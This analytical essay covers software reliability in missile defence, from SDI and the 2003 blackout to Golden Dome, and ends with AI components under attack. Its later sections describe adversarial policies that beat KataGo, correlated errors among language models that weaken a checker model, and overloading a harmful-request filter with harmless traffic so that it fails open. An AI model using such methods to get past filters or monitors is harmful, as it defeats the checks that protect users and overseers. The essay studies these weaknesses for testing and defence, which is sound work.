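Software that aims weapons uses assumptions about its targets to recognise objects, decide how often to take measurements and filter out noise. For SDI, designers would have had to guess many of the targets' properties, and the Soviet Union could have changed some of them on the day of the attack. Parnas added that nobody could predict which satellites would survive or how much work the computers would have to do. Programs with strict deadlines often have a built-in schedule for the heaviest possible load, which was unknown for SDI.

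The panel's report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), also predicted that the threat would keep changing and recommended a system that engineers could upgrade continuously. Such upgrades would help against a new Soviet missile that took years to develop, but not against a decoy that nobody had seen before the attack.

Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment found a more basic difficulty, which was that the purpose of SDI was still unsettled. Their report, *SDI* (1988), explained that defending cities would require different software from defending missile silos. At a workshop they held in January 1987, experienced developers of large systems agreed unanimously that nobody should start writing the software without a clear statement of what the system had to do.

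A mathematical proof that the program was correct would not have solved this. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science prevents the verification of even the most complex programs. Parnas answered that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Programmers have since proved much larger programs correct, but Parnas also answered that a proof, whatever the program's size, shows only that the program matches its specification. If the specification describes the enemy's decoys wrongly, a program that follows it will still shoot at decoys.

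He was equally doubtful about artificial intelligence. At the time, it often meant rules copied from human experts, and there were no experts at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

Parnas was right that designers could not fully specify the threat, but this is true of every missile defence. Iraq's lengthened Scuds broke up as they fell, and Iran switched to cluster warheads during the war of 2026. Both changes caused problems for the defenders, but Israel's defences still stopped most of the missiles in 2026. An incomplete specification makes errors likely, but designers need tests to find out how much damage those errors will do.

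### A test that could never take place

Parnas observed that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. The Eastport Study Group conceded that a strategic defence could not be tested at full scale except in a war. It proposed changing the design so that smaller tests would be enough.

It took America's nuclear missiles as the model. Nobody has tested those all at once either, but one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If 16 out of 20 test launches hit the target, planners can expect roughly 80% of a large salvo to do so, though with only 20 launches the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. The United States also has several kinds of missile, so a countermeasure against one would leave the others unaffected.

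The contractors' designs for SDI had no such independence. Every sensor and weapon was to use a shared picture of all the objects in the sky, so an error in that picture could affect the whole system. The panel judged that these designs were not feasible because they needed excessively complicated software and could not be tested adequately, so it largely agreed with Parnas about the existing designs. It blamed contractors for planning the sensors and weapons first and treating the software that coordinated them as an addition costing less than 5% of the total.

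The panel's alternative was small battle groups of satellites that would choose targets mostly from local information. Two groups might then shoot at the same missile. Tight coordination would prevent this waste, but the panel estimated that it would improve performance by only about 20%. Giving up that improvement would be a small sacrifice for a defence whose parts engineers could test separately.

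The proposal removes failures that spread from one group to another, but not those caused by faults in a program they all run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 groups works in 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, the chance that fewer than half work is negligible. Now suppose that a shared fault disables all of them in 5% of attacks and that each works 94.7% of the time otherwise. Tests of single groups still show a 90% success rate, but the whole defence fails in one attack in 20. Writing separate programs for different groups would reduce this risk but not remove it, because such programs also tend to fail on the same inputs.

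The load on each group is a further difficulty. The panel warned that complex computer systems can seem to work perfectly under light loads but fail under heavier ones, when delays and faults combine in unexpected ways. By the panel's own geometry, a weapon satellite with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5% of the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5% of the satellites could reach them while they climbed. Even if the launches were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, only about 10% could. A few groups would face almost the whole attack while the rest were out of range. A realistic test of one group would therefore need far more targets than its proportional share of the attack.

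The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* defended the programme with an argument similar to the panel's. It argued that many small programs on separate computers would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one large program, and accused the critics of assuming that the system would be one large program. But Parnas had described a network of computers whose connections might fail during the battle.

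### Simulation as a substitute

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), which ran the programme, put much of its trust in simulation. In July 1985, The New York Times reported that one of its officers, Commander Offutt, had said computers could simulate realistic tests. The Eastport Study Group made a more careful proposal to use several simulators, have independent teams check them against one another, and have engineers feed simulated attacks to the real satellites in orbit.

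Simulated attacks can cover far more cases than live ones. The Army tested Safeguard, an earlier missile defence, by firing one or two missiles at a time towards a test version in the Pacific, while a simulator could represent an attack by thousands. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that proving a simulator correct may be as hard as proving the program it tests. Comparing several simulators exposes mistakes that only one of them contains, but not mistakes they share, such as a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys that all the simulator teams took from the same intelligence report.

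No simulator could test every possible case. John Shore, a computer scientist on the advisory panel for the assessment, calculated that testing every sum an eight-digit calculator can do, at one per second, would take 1.3 billion years. That figure is consistent with counting all pairs of positive and negative numbers, of which there are about 4 × 10¹⁶. Testers must therefore pick a sample, and its value depends on how well it represents the real attack.

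*Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a paper on SDIO's own plan to develop better testing methods, found that the technology the system's planners expected to have would not meet all of its testing needs. Parnas's claim about full-scale testing therefore stands. Partial tests and simulations could have provided evidence of how well one group of satellites handled a familiar attack, but not of how often all the groups would fail together.

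### The record of first use

In a 1987 letter that the Office of Technology Assessment quoted, Parnas wrote that what matters is whether software works acceptably when customers first use it, and that even software for much simpler systems than SDI does not. The office largely accepted this pattern, noting that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification.

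The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* concluded that there was a "significant probability" that the defence would fail catastrophically in its first, and presumably only, war. The report meant a probability large enough to take seriously, but gave no number. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of expected performance. For example, a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it destroyed only 1,000.

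SDIO replied that the military had deployed other systems without a complete test, such as the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's Aegis. Minuteman is a poor example because nobody has ever fired it in a war. Confidence in it rests on each missile working independently of the others, and most SDI designs lacked that independence.

Aegis is a better example, and it has since seen heavy combat. Its ships shot down many missiles and drones over the Red Sea, so a system can work without having been tested completely. But the same combat exposed software problems across the fleet, four decades after the first Aegis ship entered service, and one ship shot down an American jet. The Navy had time to correct the software afterwards, but it would not have that time in a nuclear war.

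Both sides could draw on the Space Shuttle for support. The Eastport Study Group stressed that Shuttle software errors had delayed launches but had never appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent, which suggests that designers can protect the most important code. But the flight software stopped one early launch attempt even though the Shuttle carried four computers running one program and a fifth running another. Launch controllers can stop a countdown and try again later, which a missile defence cannot do during an attack.

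The claim that software fails at first use is too strong as a general rule. David's Sling missed with both interceptors when Israel first used it in 2018, but HMS Brilliant's Sea Wolf shot down two jets in its first engagement before it failed against the next group. First use often reveals a fault that testers missed, but it rarely reduces a defence's performance by 90%. However, none of these systems was nearly as large or as new as SDI.

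Frederick Brooks, another leading software engineer, told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software SDI needed, though he had also written that software may be more complex for its size than anything else people build. Two experts could draw different conclusions from the same history about what engineers could achieve, partly because no comparable system existed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the United States had software experience with only one kind of missile defence, which intercepts warheads at the end of their flight.

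### How much confidence the purpose required

Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what the defence was for. Parnas judged it against Reagan's speech, which asked for a defence good enough to make nuclear weapons obsolete. SDIO said it had never aimed at a leakproof shield. The first stage of its plan would destroy only some of the attacking warheads, so that Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying their targets.

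The same software could be good enough to deter an attack but useless as a replacement for nuclear missiles, because the two purposes require very different levels of confidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the software collapses in battle. A Soviet planner thinking about a surprise attack must consider the 80% chance that the defence works, which may well be enough to deter the attack. An American president who has given up nuclear missiles because of the defence faces a 20% chance of having no protection.

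The Office of Technology Assessment quoted definitions that reflect this split. Charles Zraket, who headed the defence research company MITRE, wanted a defence credible enough that nobody would ever attack it. Parnas considered it a catastrophe if the country relied on the system and then discovered a major flaw. In *Star Wars Software*, a reply to Parnas and another critic, Cohen and Seitz wrote that the Eastport panel had dealt only with technical and management questions because proposing national policy was not its job. This was a fair account of the panel's task, but without a policy nobody could specify how reliable the software had to be, so the panel had no definite standard for concluding that the software was within reach.

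### A battle too short for repairs

Military software often becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Parnas recalled that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear attack would leave no time for such repairs. According to the Eastport report, a missile climbs for several minutes, its warheads coast for 20 to 30 minutes, and the last phase may take as little as 40 seconds.

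The software would therefore have to recover from failures by itself. Parnas had seen this succeed only when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, components failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought SDI would meet none of these conditions. The panel accepted that errors would remain and proposed to limit their effects with spare components and programs that checked one another.

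Safeguard's designers had built in a general mechanism for detecting and responding to faults, but tests of the prototype revealed that they had prepared for the wrong ones. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they needed only a few weeks to change the list of faults, although the change affected perhaps 10% of the lines of code. Good design had made the repair quick, but the engineers still needed a realistic test to find the mistake and several weeks to correct it.

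For a nuclear attack, this is Parnas's most convincing premise, and better programming methods would not weaken it. It applies less well to a long conventional war. In 2026, Israeli specialists changed their air defence software within days, between attacks. During a single engagement, though, a crew is no better able to change its software than SDI's operators would have been.

### How many successes a claim needs

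The dispute had surprisingly little to do with statistics, although a simple formula shows how much a run of successful tests can prove. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

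$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

(For 10 and 30 trials the table gives the exact values, which are slightly lower than 3/*n*.)

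A system that misses a quarter of its targets could therefore still intercept ten in a row. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The Navy paid about $300,000 for flight tests of the A-7's software. At that price per trial, 30,000 trials would cost $9 billion. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need about 47,000 trials.

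The formula also separates the problem of running enough trials from the problem of making them realistic, which people often confuse. SDI did not need one-in-10,000 reliability to be useful. Thirty full-scale trials without a collapse would have shown that the probability of a catastrophic failure was below about 10%. But the trials would have had to resemble a real attack, and SDI could not have had even one that did. In contrast, engineers can test an airliner's control software in realistic flights, but they would need far too many of them.

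### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aviation authorities expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could demonstrate this for software. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 computers running at once, they would still need 342 years.

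Butler and Finelli also considered ways around this. They could not justify multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, given Knight and Leveson's experimental results. Measuring how often two very reliable programs fail together would take about as long as testing the finished system. Models that extrapolate from the falling number of errors found during debugging did not help enough either, because the last and rarest errors take too long to appear.

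Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, but they asked what a rational person should believe after a long run without a failure. For someone who starts with no particular opinion about a system, they found that the chance of a further *t* hours without a failure, after *t*₀ hours without one, is

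$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. Anyone who expects it to run for a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have been almost as confident of that before the test.

Engineers have other evidence, such as a simple design, a proof of part of the program or a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini thought this could strengthen the case for a program's reliability but saw no way to turn it into a figure like one in a billion. The very safe record of airliners with computerised controls is also evidence, but it accumulated after the authorities had approved the software, so the approval had to rest partly on judgement.

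### The alarms that failed before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure left 50 million people in eight American states and Canada without electricity. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy relied on GE Energy's XA/21 software in its control room. Early that afternoon, the software's alarm system stopped working, and the operators received no warning that it had stopped.

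The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) gives the maker's account of how the alarm program failed. A coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the program into an endless loop. New events piled up unprocessed, and within half an hour the program's server failed. A backup server took over and failed too.

This was a race condition, the kind of fault that later emptied Amazon's address record. The two writes had to coincide within a few milliseconds, which is rare when the grid is quiet. If each process writes at random *r* times an hour and each write takes *w* hours, the writes overlap about

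$$2wr^2$$

times an hour. Take an invented write time of 5 milliseconds. If each process writes once an hour, they collide about once in 360,000 hours. If each writes 100 times an hour, they collide about once in 36 hours, because 100 times as many writes cause 10,000 times as many collisions. The real fault also needed a particular combination of alarms, so the numbers are only illustrative. They show why software can run for years without trouble and then fail when alarms come in quickly.

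Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, said that the software had run for more than three million hours without this fault appearing. The rule of three then gives

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000{,}000} = \text{one in a million per hour}$$

as the upper bound on the failure rate. The blackout doesn't contradict this figure. More than 100 utilities used XA/21, so at the highest rate the bound allowed, one of them would have had a failure about every 10,000 hours, or 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 100 such systems a 77% chance of getting through the next year without a failure. A failure somewhere was never very unlikely.

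The bound was much less useful for a control room in trouble, because it averages over all the hours, most of which were calm. Suppose that one hour in 10,000 is as busy as the one in which the alarms failed. The record contains only 300 such hours, so the bound for them is 3/300, or 1% per hour, which is 10,000 times the bound for all hours. If none of the hours had been that busy, the record would contain no evidence about such conditions.

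### Whether a better test would have found the fault

Unum doubted that more testing would have revealed the error. He was probably right about more of the same tests, but the investigation by his company, GE, suggests that a different kind of test might have revealed it. GE's engineers had to reproduce the failure in a laboratory before they could explain it. They inserted delays into the program while feeding it alarms, which lengthened the period in which the error could occur. They found the error about eight weeks after the blackout.

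They knew by then that something had gone wrong, which made the search easier. But race conditions are a familiar kind of error, so a tester could insert delays without knowing where one was hidden. Peter Neumann, a specialist in computer risks at the research institute SRI International, told The Register more broadly that makers of critical systems were not using a large body of research on how to build robust software. Unum has an interest in calling the fault unfindable, although he is right that testing can never guarantee that every fault will be found.

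Operators did not know that the alarm software had failed, and this did at least as much harm as the failure itself. A screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is calm or the alarm software has stopped. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes how other warnings reached FirstEnergy by telephone. A neighbouring utility reported that a line had briefly disconnected at 2:27 p.m., but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it did not match what his own tools showed. Computer staff had restarted the main server by 3:08 p.m. without knowing that the alarms were not working, and no operator told them until 3:42 p.m.

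By then, three high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees:

| Time | Line | Load, as share of emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna-Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star-South Canton | 93% |

All three lines were within their emergency limits, although the load on Star-South Canton had risen above its normal rating. Each failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall, and each failure moved more power to the remaining lines. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, therefore looked for causes in people's decisions and excluded "the alarm processor failed". That is reasonable for the first line, which would have touched its tree even with working alarms. But the lines failed over 36 minutes, and if operators had known about the first two failures, they could have reduced the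 load before the third. A separate program that checked every minute whether the alarm software was responding would have warned them.

### Golden Dome and the Pentagon's test office

SDI never deployed its defence, but President Donald Trump revived the idea in January 2025, when he signed an executive order, *The Iron Dome for America*, for a national missile defence that he later named Golden Dome. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles as they climbed, and for protection against Russia and China as well as smaller powers. In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost $175 billion, work before the end of his term and stop close to 100% of missiles.

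Even a modest reading of that claim, that the defence stops at least 99% of missiles, would take about 300 realistic test interceptions without a miss to support. The best comparison is Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the existing American system for intercepting intercontinental missiles. Since 1999 its interceptors have hit the target in 12 of about 20 attempts. If these had been repeated trials of one unchanged system, the true success rate could be from about 36% to 81%.

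Engineers changed the interceptor several times between tests, so the tests were not repeated trials of one system. The early misses may make the current version look worse than it is. The test conditions may make it look better, because planners scheduled each test and chose its target. The first test against a target of intercontinental range took place in 2017, and the first with two interceptors in 2019, again against one target. Neither test shows how the system would handle many missiles and decoys at once, when saturation and shared faults matter most.

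Computers are much faster than in 1985, launches are cheaper, and a trial with a few orbiting interceptors is now realistic. The Eastport panel's advice to build small groups that work without tight coordination also fits the large satellite networks that companies now operate. But Golden Dome would face the same difficulty as SDI against a large Russian attack, because nobody can stage such an attack as a test. Testers could come much closer to the real conditions of an attack by a smaller country with a few missiles.

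The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons tests are realistic. Congress created the office in 1983 to get assessments independent of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He called some of its work redundant and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

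The order did not stop testing, since the services still run their own operational tests, but they have a reason to want their weapons to pass. Duplicated work costs money, though the saving is small beside $175 billion. The 3/*n* bound is valid only if the trials resemble the war, and the smaller office has fewer people to check that they do.

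## AI components under attack and heavy load

In 1985 Parnas doubted that artificial intelligence would help missile defence, partly because there were no human experts whose rules it could copy. Engineers no longer need such experts, because they can label recordings of warheads and decoys and let a training program adjust millions of numbers until the output matches the labels. The result is a learned component, a part of the system that gets its behaviour from training data rather than handwritten rules. It could handle detection, identification or weapon assignment in a missile battery, or filter harmful requests in a data centre.

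### What better sorting is worth

The invented battery from the first section can engage 16 targets and hits 90% of them. Suppose 16 warheads arrive together with 16 decoys. A crew that cannot tell them apart spends half its engagements on decoys. A learned component that labels 90% of the warheads and 10% of the decoys as warheads picks out 16 objects, which is exactly what the battery can handle:

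| Sorting | Warheads engaged | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 55% |
| Right 90% of the time | 14.4 | 19% |
| Wrong 90% of the time | 1.6 | 91% |

Sorting produces a large gain in the second row, and it addresses a real problem, since many of the Patriots fired in 1991 went after debris or false targets. In the third row, the attacker builds decoys that the component rates as more warhead-like than real warheads, and the battery does much worse than with no sorting at all.

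Learned components can also be fast. With four batteries and 20 targets, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to assign a battery to each target, too many for a computer to compare in a few seconds. The board game Go poses a similar problem with far more possibilities, but KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, can choose a move without looking ahead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, judged that it plays about as well this way as one of Europe's top 100 players. With time to look ahead, it plays much better than any human. Wang and colleagues also found a way to beat KataGo almost every time.

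### Testing without a specification

Testers can check hand-written code against a specification. Developers use a learned component to recognise drones because nobody can write down which patterns of radar echoes indicate one. A customer can still require the system to detect 99% of drones at 20 kilometres, but no specification gives the right answer for a particular echo, so testers have to rely on labelled examples. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for testing AI-enabled systems, warns that AI models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are difficult to anticipate.

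An error rate measured on examples applies to that mix of examples. This is true of any software, but testers can read hand-written code and look for limits, such as a table with room for only 100 objects. Such limits are much harder to find by reading the numbers inside a trained network.

Retraining adds another difficulty because it can change nearly every number in a network at once, whereas an inspector could have listed the few places in the Patriot's program that needed the better clock conversion. According to the manual, repeated training runs on the same data may even produce different models. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in KataGo, where an attack that defeated the latest network did not work well against a much earlier one, and an attack on the early network did not work well against later ones.

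### Shift by nature and shift by an opponent

Engineers call a difference between the data a component was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. Some shifts happen because the weather changes or a sensor ages. An opponent causes others on purpose, and these are much more dangerous. Take a camera that looks for drones, again with invented numbers:

| Conditions | Drones missed | Share of test data | Share in a rainy month | Share under attack |
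|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Rain | 5% | 9% | 49% | 0 |
| Low sun behind the drone | 40% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Average | | 1.75% | 3.35% | 40% |

If *q* is the share of each condition and *e* its error rate, nature changes the shares in

$$\sum_i q_i e_i,$$

while an opponent who knows the error rates can choose the largest *e* and attack only then. The rainy month doubles the misses, but the attacker multiplies them by 23 without inventing anything new.

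Monitoring works better against natural shifts than against deliberate ones. A wet autumn develops over weeks, so operators can notice that the pictures have changed and retrain the component. An opponent can wait until the day of the attack to introduce a change, and can create inputs that fit none of the conditions in the table, such as a drone painted in a pattern that nobody has flown before.

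### A Go program that lost to a weak opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo trained mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates a position without looking ahead, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of continuations examined, called visits, measures the computation used for a move.

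Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then hand-coded a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

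Repeating the training against the corrected program produced a different attack. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo does not protect the ring in time, although a human player easily could.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
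| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The rule about passing applied only to the first two rows. At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and at 10 million it needs over an hour per move on good home equipment. The last row is based on 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable for an adversary that loses to human amateurs.

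KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99% for most of a lost game, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. An operator watching that estimate would have had no useful warning. Ordinary strong play did not activate this latent fault. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited it.

Once the researchers understood the trick, a person could use it without a computer's help. One of them, an expert player, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose.

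### Defences that held until the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by making 0.08% of the program's practice games start from positions with such a ring, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. With this training, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games by May 2023, even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

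But the researchers only had to train the adversary further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest and tried two more defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network that KataGo uses, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each time, they then trained a fresh attack:

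| Defended program | KataGo-side visits | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Extra practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used variants of the ring that differed in its size or the stones inside it. To a human, the variants were about equally easy to answer. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and later loses because of it. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

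The defences did make attacks harder. More search also helped. The attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. Still, the attack in the fourth row of the table took only 26% of the computing used to train the program it beat.

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo against them, and each new version usually beat every adversary it had already faced. Tseng and colleagues concluded that stopping any fixed attack takes little computing. They thought training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but nobody had such a collection, and nine rounds were not enough to produce one.

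Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network and cut the adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and KataGo's earlier defences had also passed this kind of test. They did not report training a new adversary against their network. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, dated April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still concluded that none of their defences withstood an attacker who adapts.

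Similar contests in other settings have had similar results, though the evidence is thinner. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that existing countermeasures did little against its attacks in the computer game StarCraft II. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes attacking and defending programs that revised themselves for eight generations, in one run with a driving system and one with a humanoid robot. New attacks beat old defences, new defences recovered part of the loss, and some failures persisted throughout. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attacker began targeting the new defence itself.

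### How closely Go resembles a real defence

A Go program should be easy to defend, because the rules are exact, the attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the program is far better than any human at ordinary play. A radar has to deal with noise, broken equipment and objects nobody has seen before. If engineers cannot make a Go program safe against a determined opponent, they will probably find it harder still to protect a learned component in a missile battery.

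The attackers in these experiments, however, could play against a copy of the program as often as they liked, and the ring attack took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor. A country that fires missiles at a battery gets a few dozen attempts and often cannot see why one succeeded. This is a good reason to expect real attacks to be cruder, and to keep the component's software secret.

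Secrecy gives limited protection, though. An attacker who buys or captures one battery can practise on it, much as Argentina could study Coventry's type of radar on its own ships. An attack can also work against programs the attacker never had. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs by other teams. Those rates are low, so using a different program did protect against an attack designed for KataGo. But human players who understood the attack later used it to beat both programs and several others.

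Researchers are not certain why separately built programs share this weakness. KataGo's developer had suspected the convolutional network, but the vision transformer had the weakness too. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play training a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to defend a ring. A detector trained on labelled recordings would not have this problem, but its recordings can leave out the important cases just as easily.

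### Different models, same mistakes

Copies of one model, like copies of any program, generally fail on the same inputs. If a thousand cameras run the same network, an attacker who finds a pattern that hides a drone from one camera can use it to hide the drone from all of them.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They took multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which two models were both wrong, to see how often they had picked the same wrong answer:

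| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

On the first leaderboard, every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Buying from different suppliers makes only a modest difference. After adjusting for the other measured factors, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their remaining errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

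Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement above chance, since good models would choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The result still matters to a designer, who needs to know whether a second model will catch the first one's errors, whatever their cause.

Knight and Leveson had measured something different with their 27 programs, namely how often programs fail on the same input at all. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives an idea of this for language models. Of more than 12,000 questions, 160 defeated all 37 models tested. If each model had independently missed half the questions, which is a generous assumption, the expected number would be

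$$12{,}000 \times 0.5^{37} \approx 0.0000001.$$

As with the 27 programs, some inputs are hard for all the models. On these 160 questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, which is what random choice would give, to 100%.

Voting among models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

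A filter can block a request whenever any of its models flags it, even if the others do not. This catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. If each of 15 models independently flags 2% of harmless requests, the filter blocks 26% of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵). It would block slightly fewer if the models tended to flag the same harmless requests.

### One model checking another

Some defences use a second AI model to check the first. The quality of this arrangement depends on a number that ordinary tests do not measure. Let A be the event that the first model misses an attack and B the event that the checker misses it. Then

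$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

where the last term is the checker's miss rate on the attacks that the first model has already missed. Suppose the first model misses 5% of attacks and the checker 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.5%. But if the checker misses 60% of the attacks that got past the first model, both miss 3%. The checker has then reduced the misses by less than half instead of by nine tenths. A test on a general collection of attacks would give 10% for the checker in both cases. Testers need to collect the first model's failures and try the checker on those.

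An opponent makes this worse by looking for inputs that pass both models and repeating them. The 60% figure could then approach 100%, even if it was accurate when the testers measured it.

Using AI to mark tests can also distort the results. Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers because human markers are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that the marking model overrates models less accurate than itself, since it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. This effect was strongest for models from the same company. The marking model also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of marking model and tested model against correct answers from another source.

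Hand-written rules are a useful addition for the same reason. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early was crude, but it blocked the first attack completely and did not depend on the network's evaluations. It did nothing against the ring attack because nobody had thought to write a rule for that.

### When the model cannot keep up

Learned components often need a lot of computing power, so a surge in load can overwhelm them even if every judgement they make is right. The designer has to decide in advance what happens to requests they can't process in time. For example, a filter can let unchecked requests through (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed).

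As an example with invented numbers, a filter uses a large model that catches 95% of harmful requests and can check 100 requests a second. A smaller model on the same computer catches only 70% but is ten times as fast. Normally 80 requests arrive each second, and then a surge brings 400:

| Response to the surge | Harmful requests that get through | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Let the excess through unchecked | 76% | 0 |
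| Refuse the excess | 1% | 75% |
| Check everything with the smaller model | 30% | 0 |

The filter let through only 5% of harmful requests before the surge, so each response has a serious drawback. An attacker can also create the surge with 320 harmless requests a second. If the filter then fails open, most of the attacker's harmful requests get past it. If it fails closed, the attack shuts out three quarters of ordinary users without having to deceive the model. These figures leave out false alarms.

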